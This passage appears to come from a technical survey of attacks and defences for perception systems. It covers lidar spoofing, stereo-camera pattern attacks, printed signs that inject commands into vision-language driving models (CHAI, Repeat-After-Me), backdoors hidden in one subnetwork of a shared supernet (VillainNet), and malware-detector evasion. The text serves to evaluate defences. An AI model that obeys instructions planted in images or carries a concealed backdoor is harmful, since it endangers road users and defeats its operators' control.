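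Timing randomisation does not stop a removal attack, because the attacker floods the sensor with pulses and does not need to time them exactly. Pulse fingerprinting offers more protection. The lidar sends pulses in pairs, changes the interval within each pair at random, and accepts an echo only if its interval matches. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, found this feature in three mass-produced sensors, the Livox Mid-360, the Hesai XT32 and the Hesai AT128.

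Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with one another. Unlike a neighbouring lidar, which matches the interval only by accident, an attacker can look for a way to match it. A flood contains pairs of pulses with many different intervals, so some pass the check by chance. A stricter check would let fewer through, but a more complex fingerprint would need more laser light, which could harm people's eyes or leave less power for measuring long distances.

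Fingerprinting did reasonably well against the removal attack known in 2024. That attack fully defeated the Mid-360, but it removed no more than about 20% of the points from the two Hesai sensors, the AT128 and XT32. Sato and colleagues then adapted the attack, using rough knowledge of when the lidar scans the object they wanted to hide. With the equipment stationary, the new attack removed every point in the target area from the AT128 and 96% from the XT32. In an outdoor test, a real car 12 metres away disappeared from the XT32's detections 98% of the time.

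### Attacks on a car at 60 km/h

Lidar attacks had never worked in realistic traffic conditions. Earlier physical tests had reached speeds of at most 5 km/h and distances of at most 15 metres. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a paper on malware hidden inside lidars, still describes spoofing as hard to sustain against a moving vehicle because it needs precise aiming and timing.

Sato and colleagues built a roadside system that follows the lidar on an approaching car, and presented it at NDSS in 2025. It worked from up to 110 metres away. On a private road, they drove a car past a pedestrian standing beside the lane, four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The table gives the share of measurements in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The attack figures are for 60 km/h.

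| Distance to the pedestrian | Livox Horizon, attacked | Livox Horizon, no attack | Hesai AT128, attacked | Hesai AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |

The paper's headline success rate of at least 96% comes from the Livox Horizon, a lidar that randomises its timing but is not among the sensors identified as having fingerprinting. The attack hid the pedestrian until the car was 20 metres away, which is about the distance the car needs to brake from 60 km/h, excluding reaction time.

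The adapted attack clearly worked against the fingerprinted AT128 at 40 metres and beyond. It had no measurable effect at 20–30 metres, where the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without it. A car at 60 km/h covers those ten metres in 0.6 seconds, enough for about six scans at a typical ten per second. If the detector has an independent 50% chance of missing the pedestrian in each scan, it will miss in all six only 1.6% of the time. The car would therefore probably detect the pedestrian at least once, though perhaps too late to stop.

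Sato and colleagues attribute this mainly to their own receiver, which sometimes failed to detect the lidar's light and which they expect an attacker could improve. Fingerprinting therefore contributed little to the result.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a small development vehicle driven by Autoware.ai, an open-source software package. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car, but under attack it hit the car, in a test with a top speed of 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. The vehicle used a first-generation lidar, the VLP-32c, which has no fingerprinting, so no single test combined high speed, a fingerprinted lidar and software in control of the car. Sato and colleagues warned several self-driving companies before publication, and acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have countermeasures.

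As a defence, they recommend that cars check whether the lidar is working and slow down if it is not. A flood of pulses leaves an unusually random pattern in the point cloud, which a car could detect by measuring entropy, or disorder. They do not test this idea, but it is plausible, and *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* also describes jamming as typically detectable from abrupt changes in the density of points. However, detecting the attack would not reveal the missing pedestrian, and an attacker who only wants to hold up traffic would still succeed if the car slowed down or stopped.

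### Recovering the real echo

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, present a prototype lidar chip designed to reject false pulses before they become points. The lidar randomly varies the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the interval between them. For measurement $k$, it accepts an echo only if

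$$|\Delta\hat{t} - \Delta t_k| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat{r} - r_k| \le \epsilon$$

Here $\Delta t_k$ and $r_k$ are the interval and strength ratio that the lidar sent, and the same symbols with hats are the values it measures. The tolerances are $\tau$ and $\epsilon$. A distant or dark object weakens both pulses equally, so a pair sent with strengths of 5 to 3 returns with the same ratio. A flood of equally strong pulses has a ratio of 1 to 1, so it fails the check even when the interval matches.

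In an indoor test with a pedestrian at 40 metres, the method protected 73% of the point cloud under attack, compared with 0% without it. Partial protection may still be useful, because Sato and colleagues found that an attack apparently had to remove at least 95% of a pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely.

The experiment was still some way from a working product. Nonaka and colleagues scanned the scene twice with different laser strengths and applied the check to the recorded data afterwards, so the chip did not authenticate any pulses live. They used only the older removal attack, not the version adapted to fingerprinting. They also acknowledge that stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require an additional defence.

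Another approach, from April 2026, is to look for the real echo among the false pulses instead of trying to keep them out. Lidars usually record how the returning light varies over time, called the full waveform, but keep only the strongest peak. The full waveform often still contains the real echo. Many newer lidars also measure several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so every receiver records the same false pulses, while the real echoes differ between directions.

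Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, trained a neural network called PULSAR-Net to use these differences. It marks the parts of the waveform that come from the attack, and the system removes them and takes the highest remaining peak. The training data were all synthetic, with slightly randomised pulse timing to cover more attacks than the known ones. On a production-ready lidar under real attacks, the reconstruction rate for hidden vehicles was 92% in static scenes and 73% while driving. (The chip's 73% is a share of points, so the two figures are not comparable.)

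The main obstacle is access to raw waveforms. Commercial lidars typically do not provide them, according to *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026). Yoshida's team included engineers from Sony's semiconductor company and developed its lidar with a major supplier. A lidar manufacturer could therefore build in the defence, but a car company that buys finished lidars could not easily add it.

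### Repeated patterns and stereo cameras

A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. Software finds the same point in both, measures how far it has shifted, and calculates the distance as

$$Z = \frac{fB}{\delta}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the cameras and $\delta$ the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a shift of 20 pixels means a distance of 15 metres.

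The software chooses the shift with the lowest matching cost $C$, a measure of how much the two patches of image differ. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repetition causes trouble. If a pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, then

$$C(x,\delta) \approx C(x,\delta+ns)$$

for every whole number $n$. Suppose the object at 15 metres has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. Shifts of 15 and 25 pixels then match about as well as the correct 20, and the software may place the object at 20 or 12 metres.

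In *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues tested how far an attacker could exploit this in two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two popular commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, simple repeating patterns made real obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving program. The attack also worked in simulation at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

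In the driving scenario, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, notes that a striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker. That gives manufacturers a reason to fix the problem even if they consider deliberate attacks unlikely.

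Whether a repeated pattern fools a stereo camera depends on its design. In *DepthVanish*, a simple repeated pattern on a small patch barely changed the distance estimate (7.1 metres for a true distance of 7), and only a more structured design worked. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also found repeated blocks among the three most effective features of a patch, and tested patches with cameras on a ground vehicle. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) instead covered whole objects with a computed texture that blends them into the background. Together, these papers are good evidence that stereo matching has a general weakness, although the results for any one pattern may not carry over to another camera.

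Existing defences did not stop the attack in Bhupathiraju and colleagues' tests. Their own defence uses the similarity scores from the matching step to detect and suppress false depths. This addresses the cause directly, because several equally good matches indicate that the distance is ambiguous. If the ambiguity cannot be resolved, the car still needs another sensor to measure the distance.

### Tape, scratches and mirrors

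An attacker can also put a particular kind of tape over the outer surface of a lidar or camera. Marco Calipari and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) did this in *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* (2026), which TUM's *M.Sc. Marco Calipari* lists as a best paper at VehicleSec, a conference on vehicle security. The attacker has to touch the car, but Laskov notes in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (2026) that both sensors are accessible from outside and owners seldom check them for tape. Unlike a roadside laser, the tape travels with the car and needs no aiming.

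*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which scratches on a camera's lens shift the estimated depth. Fingerprinting would not help against tape on a lidar, because the returning light is the lidar's own. Inspecting the sensors, or testing them against an object at a known distance, might catch both the scratches and the tape, but only if someone does it before every journey.

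Mirrors also get around fingerprinting. *MirrorDrift* (2026) uses them because newer lidars increasingly restrict injected light. A mirror beside the road redirects the lidar's pulse to another object and back, so the object appears in the wrong place with a valid fingerprint. This attack is meant to make the car misjudge its own position.

*MirrorGuard* (2026) is a defence that relies partly on brightness. In its recordings, the false objects were 14–17% as bright as the background at the same range. An operator who expects brighter reflections has to switch off the brightness check and rely on the remaining evidence. The researchers also tested the defence against attackers who knew its whole design. In simulated drives, an attacker could place the false object next to a real one in the hope that the defence would delete both. The defence removed at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's points and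 1.2% of a car's, which should leave enough to detect either. These results come from the defence's inventors, but few of the other defences here have been tested against such well-informed attackers.

### When sensors check one another

Self-driving cars commonly combine cameras, lidar and radar, a practice known as sensor fusion. Guesmi and Shafique say its basic assumption is that at least one sensor will usually provide reliable information. If that assumption holds, an attacker would have to fool several sensors at once.

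Combining sensors protects against crude attacks. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that spoofing attacks that had worked on lidar alone could not disrupt a combination of camera and lidar. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on cameras alone had limited effect in cars with several sensors. But it identified lidar as a critical component, so the protection depends on which sensor is attacked.

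Hallyburton and colleagues then designed an attack in which the false lidar points are consistent with the camera image. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so if the false points lie slightly in front of or behind a real car, in the same direction, the camera image still shows a car where the lidar detects one. Duke University's *WARNING: Objects in Driverless Car Sensors May Be Closer Than They Appear* explains that a few such points can be enough to confuse the system.

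This "frustum attack", named after the shape of the camera's field of view, compromised six types of perception system, three of them combining camera and lidar. According to Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, it also went undetected by three specialised defences, including CARLO, which had done well against earlier spoofing. CARLO's earlier success is little evidence that it would stop an attacker who keeps the false points consistent with the scene.

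Fusion can also fail because the software relies on some sensors more than others. Shahriar and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, delayed sensor data on the car's internal network and found that object detection depended too heavily on lidar. An attacker can also target both sensors together. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a review of attacks on perception, simulated an attack that combined infrared light aimed at the camera with lidar spoofing, so that both sensors reported the same false object. Aligning the two attacks on a moving car would be harder than in simulation.

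Radar should help against the frustum attack because it measures distance independently of lidar and cameras. But the experiments above mainly pair lidar with cameras, so they do not show how much radar helps. Sato and colleagues note that researchers have also attacked radar and ultrasonic sensors. They conclude that fusion generally improves robustness but is far from a sufficient defence.

A check against sensors that do not rely on outside signals is harder to fool with light. Nagata and colleagues compare the car's position according to lidar with its movement according to inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Their system calculates

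$$D = w_{\text{ori}}E_{\text{orientation}} + w_{\text{speed}}E_{\text{speed}}$$

The two $E$ terms measure the disagreement about direction and speed, and the weights $w$ put them on a common scale. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the car ignores the lidar position and relies on the inertial sensors until the attack ends. The method detected spoofing with over 90% accuracy and needs no extra hardware.

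Inertial estimates of a car's position drift over time, and an error of 0.29 metres can take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. A defence that relies on these estimates therefore works better against short attacks than long ones. It also protects only the car's estimate of its own position, since an inertial sensor cannot detect a pedestrian.

Inertial sensors are also vulnerable. USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026) describes an attack by Jongsoo Han and Seulbae Kim that adds a false bias to a drone's gyroscope. The flight controls react at once, but the inconsistency shows up in GPS data only later, so a cross-check has to catch false data before the vehicle acts on it. In over 85% of attempts, the attack steered drones into a target area with a radius of 10 metres. It evaded a leading anomaly detector and also worked on real drones.

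There is still little evidence from real vehicles on cross-checking. The crash into the inflatable car involved lidar-based detection, and a stereo camera triggered the emergency braking. Neither experiment tested a production car with camera, lidar and radar against a coordinated attack. There is also little sign that criminals use these methods. In his keynote at the same conference, André Weimerskirch of the security company Block Harbor said that confirmed vehicle security incidents were still largely limited to theft and chip tuning.

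### Readiness of the defences

| Defence | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timing randomisation | 5 against false objects, 2 against removal | Commercial sensors use it and it prevents exact timing, but a flood needs none |
| Pulse fingerprinting | 3 | It weakened the older attack on two of three sensors, but the adapted attack overcame it |
| Chip with variable pulse strength | 3 | Promising indoor data, but no live authentication and no adapted attack |
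| PULSAR-Net | 5 | Real attacks on a production-ready lidar while driving, though it needs full waveforms |
| Entropy check for jamming | 2 | Sato and colleagues propose it without testing it |
| Similarity check for stereo cameras | 4 | It targets the cause, but outsiders have yet to confirm it |
| *MirrorGuard* | 4 | Informed attackers tested it, mostly in simulation |
| Camera–lidar fusion | 3 | It stops crude spoofing but not consistent false points |
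| Inertial check on position | 4 | Over 90% detection accuracy, but no protection for object detection |

Pulse fingerprinting and fusion would both get a 9 for their original purposes, preventing interference and improving perception respectively. Everyday use has shown that they do this, but not that they stop attackers, because ordinary traffic contains few or none. A buyer who sees fingerprinting in a lidar's specifications should therefore ask for results against the adapted attack.

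Independent confirmation is also scarce. Kentaro Yoshioka of Keio University co-wrote the NDSS attack paper, the chip paper, PULSAR-Net, *D-SLAMSpoof* and *Illusion of Depth*. His group has the roadside attack system and two of the defences, so it could repeat the 60 km/h drives with each defence running live. An outside team would then need to design its own attack on the defence that did better.

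## Driving models that read text or learn to drive end to end

Most of the car defences described so far protect only one step in driving. Older driving software uses separate programs to detect objects, predict how they will move, plan a path and steer. Newer designs merge some or all of these steps into one trained network, and some include a language model that can read text. Researchers have attacked newer designs both with and without language models, mostly in simulation, and the few defences built for them are still early experiments.

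### One network in place of a chain

An end-to-end driving model takes in sensor data and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands, or a path for a simple controller to follow. Developers train it on recordings of good driving, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and receives a reward for good results. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), a survey since revised to cover 86 papers, points out that a small error in the camera image can pass through the whole network and become visible only as a wrong turn, so engineers have trouble finding where it began.

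In the older chain of separate components, a defender can also check the object detector's list of boxes and labels. A label that suddenly changes from pedestrian to lorry is suspicious. The parts of an end-to-end network exchange long rows of numbers with no agreed meaning, which are harder to check in this way.

A vision-language model takes questions about pictures and answers them in ordinary language. DriveLM, a research system, gives such a model images from six cameras and a series of questions about the scene, then turns the answers into an action such as "brake".

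End-to-end driving has reached customers. In 2024 Tesla released version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which it described as an end-to-end network for city streets. Demontis and colleagues name Waymo and Tesla as users of reinforcement learning, but they rely on a 2022 conference paper. There is less evidence that vision-language models are in use. None of the studies below identifies a production car in which such a model chooses the manoeuvres, so their results don't measure how often attacks succeed against cars on sale in late 2026.

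Some manufacturers also use fewer sensors than before. Tesla began removing radar from new cars in 2021 and relies mainly on cameras. False lidar pulses cannot affect a camera-only car, but such a car also has no lidar readings to check against its cameras when an attack causes them to misread a scene. Demontis and colleagues doubt that a manufacturer would add a lidar only as a defence.

### Why a sign can act as a command

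Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe a vision-language model as

$$y = f_l\left(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\right)$$

Here $f_v$ turns the camera image $I$ into numbers, $f_t$ does the same for the operator's written instructions $p$, and the language model $f_l$ produces the answer $y$ from both. The two sets of numbers share one space, and nothing in the formula distinguishes instructions from text in the scene, so words on a sign can influence the answer in much the same way as words from the operator.

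According to *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), vision-language models can follow written instructions inside images without any special training. A conventional sign reader does not have this weakness, because a cardboard sign with the word "Proceed" matches none of its fixed classes. So the stickers and posters in the earlier section had to imitate or hide a real sign.

Developers cannot defend a driving model by making it ignore text, because a car has to obey the signs that road workers hold up. Burbano and colleagues note that self-driving cars already struggle with these signs.

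### The CHAI attack

The attacker in *CHAI* can put up a sign but cannot touch the vehicle. The attack is black-box, though the attacker knows the operator's instructions and can query the model beforehand. The aim is to find one sign that works in many pictures of a scene:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f\left(p,\, g(I_i;\pi)\right) = y_i^t\right]$$

The function $g$ adds a sign with wording and colours $\pi$ to picture $I_i$. The sum counts the pictures for which the model $f$ gives the attacker's chosen answer $y_i^t$.

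The search first uses a second language model to propose short commands, then to propose more based on which ones worked, until it has a list of about ten. A sampling method then draws combinations of wording and colours, keeps the most successful ones and draws more like them. Changing the colours can be enough to make the attack succeed. With GPT-4o as its model, DriveLM correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a "Proceed" sign, but drove on when the same word appeared in different colours.

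Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model produced the attacker's answer. For the first three rows, they used pictures that they had not used to design the sign.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (DriveLM) | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
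| Drone choosing a roof to land on | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone looking for a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the path | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

GPT-4o was the more vulnerable model, probably because it reads text better. The driving result for InternVL is weaker than it looks, because the model gave the attacker's answer a third of the time even without the sign, and the sign added only 18 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives a top rate of 95.5%, but the highest rate in its tables is 92.5%.

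The driving test used still photographs from a public collection of street scenes. For the physical test, the researchers printed the signs and photographed them with a small robot car's camera while a second robot car blocked the way. In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then gave the sign as a reason to proceed. The physical test counted an attack as successful if the model gave a wrong command in response to a photograph, and Burbano and colleagues do not report how often the robot crashed. They ran one complete simulation, of a drone. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a "Safe to land" sign.

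None of the tests used a production car. A real car might have an emergency brake that does not depend on the language model.

### Defences against written commands

Burbano and colleagues tested no defences, but they suggest filters that detect text in the image, training the model to resist such signs, and certified defences against patches. The masking method described earlier, which is a certified defence, would be difficult to use here because it guarantees an answer only if the model also gets it right with parts of the image covered. If one small stop sign is the only reason for the car to stop, the mask that covers the sign removes that reason, and the method can't guarantee the answer. It would also have to run a large language model at least 36 times per image.

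GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models still have the problem. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) attacked three of them with text in images, though not in driving tasks. The attack succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and 85% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper also tested three simple defences: telling the model to treat the image as data, blurring the image by halving its resolution and restoring it, and extracting the text first with a separate program. None brought the success rate close to zero on all three models, even though the attack was not adapted to any of the defences.

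*NutVLM* (2026) proposes a defence for vision-language driving models, and *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) proposes one for a wider class of systems that act on visual input. The second paper also describes how an attacker can strengthen a command with a warning symbol, so a defence that recognises only plain commands would be easy to evade.

### A backdoor in one subnetwork out of billions

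A supernet is a network that contains many smaller ones, up to $10^{19}$ in a common design, which share the same parameters. A car could use a large, accurate subnetwork when it drives slowly through a storm and a small, fast one when it drives faster in sunshine. Training a supernet can take more than a thousand GPU hours, so organisations often share trained ones, which gives attackers a chance to tamper with them.

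Ordinary poisoning spreads through the shared parameters to nearly every subnetwork, so a defender can find the backdoor by checking any one of them. Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025), in *VillainNet*, confine it to the subnetwork the attacker wants. Their method minimises a loss of essentially this form:

$$\Omega = \delta(s_p, s_r)\; CE\left(y_c, f(x_p;\theta_{s_r})\right) + p_1\, CE\left(y_t, f(x_p;\theta_{s_p})\right)$$

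$CE$ is the usual classification loss and $x_p$ is an image with the trigger. The first term trains a randomly drawn subnetwork $s_r$ to keep giving the correct label $y_c$. It counts more when the distance $\delta$ between $s_r$ and the target subnetwork $s_p$ is larger. The second term, with weight $p_1$, trains $s_p$ to give the attacker's label $y_t$.

One way to measure a subnetwork's distance from the target is to divide the difference in the number of operations they need by the range across the supernet. In one supernet, subnetworks need between 123 and 445 million operations, a range of 322 million. If the target needs 230 million, a subnetwork that needs 214 million has a distance of 16/322, or 0.05, and the largest has a distance of 215/322, or 0.67. Training therefore suppresses the backdoor about 13 times as strongly in the largest subnetwork as in the one that needs 214 million.

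The headline success rate is about 99%, but on traffic-sign images it ranged from 75% to 99.6%, depending on the target, while the other subnetworks in the main comparison mostly stayed close to chance. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed. The tests covered only image classifiers, with no vehicle or driving simulator.

The claim that detection takes 66 times more computation is based on an average over 12 versions of the attack. For each version, Oygenblik and colleagues sampled 1,000 subnetworks and counted those in which the backdoor was unusually active. The count ranged from 4 to 67, so a defender who checks subnetworks at random would need between 15 and 250 attempts on average to find one, with a mean of 66 across the versions. In the hardest case, 250 checks would still miss the backdoor 37% of the time, and the defender would need about 750 for a 95% chance of finding it. The researchers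 measured activity with their own trigger, which a real defender would not have.

A manufacturer knows how its car chooses subnetworks, so it doesn't have to sample them at random. If the car only ever uses 20, engineers can check just those, because a backdoor in any other subnetwork would not work on the road. Nobody has tested this approach, and it still needs a reliable check for each subnetwork. The backdoor defences that Abad and colleagues compared gave erratic results even on ordinary networks.

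The movements of other vehicles can also trigger a backdoor, and a defence that looks for suspicious patches in images would not find such a trigger. Chen et al. (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents*, planted backdoors of this kind in five driving agents. They also trained the agents on similar movements that should not set off the backdoor, which makes it less likely to be discovered by accident.

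### AD², a detector with a perfect score

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how much three camera attacks impair two end-to-end driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. The first attack simulates sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. The second imitates electromagnetic interference, which adds coloured strips to the picture. The third makes small pixel changes that cause a detector to report objects that aren't there.

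CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for every offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. An agent that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. Transfuser scored 100 without an attack and 0.13 with constant blur. Even blur on one frame in 11, about twice a second, cut its score to 36, the same as finishing the route but hitting two vehicles. Its score fell even though the attacks did not affect the car's other sensors.

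All the runs used the same 1.1-kilometre route, and the results are noisy. Interfuser scored 74 with no attack but 100 in three of the attacked runs. The damage from constant blur is too large to be chance, but the smaller differences mean little.

The detector, AD², compares images from three overlapping cameras with one another and with the previous frame, then labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 normal ones. An earlier detector, CyberDet, reached 98.1% accuracy. AD² has 1.1 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as CyberDet, and takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample, so speed would not be an obstacle.

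The perfect score is weaker evidence of security than it seems. Sahu and colleagues ran the attacks in closed-loop simulation, where each action changes what the car sees next, but they tested the detector only on recorded frames. They had also trained it on the same three attacks. When they tried to detect attacked images only by how much they differed from normal ones, the blur stood out somewhat but the other two attacks did not. The detector might therefore miss an unfamiliar attack.

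The attackers also did not know about the detector. Several of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017 looked strong under this zero-knowledge condition. Sahu and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or radio signals. That is reasonable for the two attacks on camera hardware, but not for the third attack, which already controls individual pixels.

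False alarms are also a concern. There were none in 1,780 normal samples, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, which at 20 frames a second would mean two false alarms a minute. The samples also came from one route, so the real uncertainty is larger. Sahu and colleagues leave the response to an alarm, such as parking safely, to future work.

### Still no defence tested on a real vehicle

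In their survey, Demontis and colleagues found only two defences for reinforcement learning that had been evaluated on driving tasks, one on a straight road and one at a junction. They write that no mitigation has been tested on a real vehicle. The survey first appeared in 2022, but the revised version, which covers work from 2025, keeps this statement.

Of the newer studies above, *CHAI* tested no defence and AD² was tested only in simulation. A manufacturer may have run private tests, but in the open literature the evidence is stronger for lidar, where PULSAR-Net has at least been tested against real attacks on a moving vehicle.

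### What a new design does to old ratings

NASA's rule that a major improvement starts again at level 1 is too strict for defences that work outside the driving model. PULSAR-Net repairs lidar data before any model receives them, so it should keep most of its rating when the model changes, as long as the car still has a lidar and engineers test the defence again with the new model.

Defences that work inside the older chain of separate components are harder to carry over to these models. An object tracker or a memory for signs needs a list of detected objects, which an end-to-end network may not produce. Sahu and colleagues make the same point about several earlier attack detectors. Adversarial training can in principle be applied to any network, but its good results come from image classifiers, so a driving model trained this way would need its own tests.

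Older attacks can also become less effective. When Burbano and colleagues tried a conventional adversarial patch on a vision-language model, it succeeded only 10% of the time while covering 5.5% of the image. But the attackers found a replacement that needs only a printed sign, and no defence has been developed as quickly.

| Defence | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple defences against text in images | 2 | None worked reliably on all three models, even without an adapted attack |
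| Certified patch defence for vision-language driving | 2 | A suggestion without results, and masks may hide real signs |
| Checking sampled subnetworks for backdoors | 2 | The cost is a calculation, and nobody ran a practical detector |
| AD² | 3 | Perfect on three known attacks, but on recorded frames and against unaware attackers |
| Robust training for learned driving policies | 3 | Simplified driving simulations only |
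| Separate safety controller | 3 | It may have limited the damage to Interfuser, but constant blur still cut the score to 1.5 |

The safety controller in the last row overrides unsafe actions. Sahu and colleagues credit it with making Interfuser more robust than Transfuser, but it also made the agent so cautious that it ran out of time on the normal route. A controller that measured distance with its own radar would not read text or depend on a blurred camera. Researchers could test one cheaply by repeating the *CHAI* experiment with the robot car actually moving and counting how often it stops before hitting the obstacle.

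## Malware and network intrusion detectors

Companies that make security software can update it within hours and check each file in several ways, which is much harder for carmakers. But criminals try to get past security products every day. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 512,847 malicious software packages found in 2024, 156% more than the year before. Google uses a defence against adversarial examples in Gmail, but most other defences for security software still fail when attackers make changes that the defenders did not expect.

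### From a file or a connection to a score

Antivirus companies keep their designs secret, but Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, describe the typical product as three checks in a row, with the cheapest first:

1. Signature matching compares the file with byte patterns from known malware and with a list of known harmless files. It takes hundredths of a second.
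2. Static analysis uses a trained model to judge the file without running it. It takes a fraction of a second.
3. Dynamic analysis runs the program in an isolated environment, and another model judges its behaviour. It often takes several seconds.

The static model needs each file converted into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) lists the features in EMBER, a widely used academic standard from 2018. These features include the file's size, the system functions it imports, how random each part looks, how often each byte value occurs and how many web addresses its text contains.

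The usual model consists of many small decision trees, each of which adds to or subtracts from a total $s$. The model converts the total into a probability that the file is malware:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Suppose the trees' outputs add up to 2.0 for a malicious file. This gives a probability of 0.88, which is above the threshold of 0.871 that Košťál and Jureček used, so a detector with that threshold raises an alarm. If an attacker adds harmless content that lowers the total to 1.5, the probability falls to 0.82 and the file passes.

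An intrusion detector looks for attacks in network traffic. It typically groups packets into connections and describes each connection by its protocol, its duration and the number of packets and bytes. A trained model turns these features into a score. Some newer detectors represent computers as points in a graph and connections as lines between them, and look for unusual connections.

### Why the altered program has to work

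Changing one byte of a program may stop it from starting, whereas an image can tolerate a few wrong pixels. Many papers avoid this difficulty by changing the features directly, without producing a program. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "inverse mapping problem" for the gap between changing features and changing a program. In Android malware detection, most features are yes-or-no answers, such as whether an app can send text messages. An attacker can turn a "no" into a "yes" by adding code, but turning a "yes" into a "no" may remove the function that made the app malicious.

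A problem-space attack changes the real object, such as a working program, and not only the numbers fed to the model. McFadden and colleagues adopt four conditions for such an attack:

- It uses only changes that an attacker could make in practice.
- The program keeps its malicious behaviour.
- The program looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The changes survive any cleaning that the detector does before its analysis.

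Network traffic has similar constraints. Suppose a connection has 10 packets and 6,000 bytes, and an attack on the features lowers the byte count to 300. The packets would then average 30 bytes each, but the headers of an ordinary internet packet take up at least 40, so no such connection can exist. *Functionality-Preserving Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Classification* (McCarthy, Ghadafi and colleagues, 2022) points out that a suitable firewall rejects malformed packets anyway. According to *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026), attacks borrowed from image recognition often produce invalid records, such as records with two values where only one is possible, and researchers still count them when they score a model.

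These constraints make a large difference to some attacks. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) presents *MalGuise*, a black-box attack on Windows malware detectors. In a sample of its successful files, more than 91% behaved like the original malware when run. For an older attack the share was 39–51%, so about half of its apparent successes would have been useless to a criminal. *Tarallo* (2025), which attacks detectors that judge programs by their behaviour, ran each altered program five times and also found that having to keep real malware working made the attack less effective.

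Some malware may have no undetected version at all. *Phantomware* (2026) states this limit formally. If $\mathcal{V}(m)$ is the set of all working variants of a malicious program $m$, and $D$ equals 1 when the detector raises an alarm, then no attack can succeed when

$$D(m') = 1 \quad \text{for every } m' \in \mathcal{V}(m)$$

An attack may find many undetected variants of one program and none of another, so its average success rate can hide a group of programs whose variants the detector usually catches.

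Feature-space tests can also understate the threat. Researchers limit changes to a picture because a person would notice large ones, but users don't look at a program's bytes. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, note that malware with 1,000 changed bytes is still malware if it does the same harm. A defence that holds only against small changes is therefore of little use in malware detection.

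### Tests against commercial antivirus products

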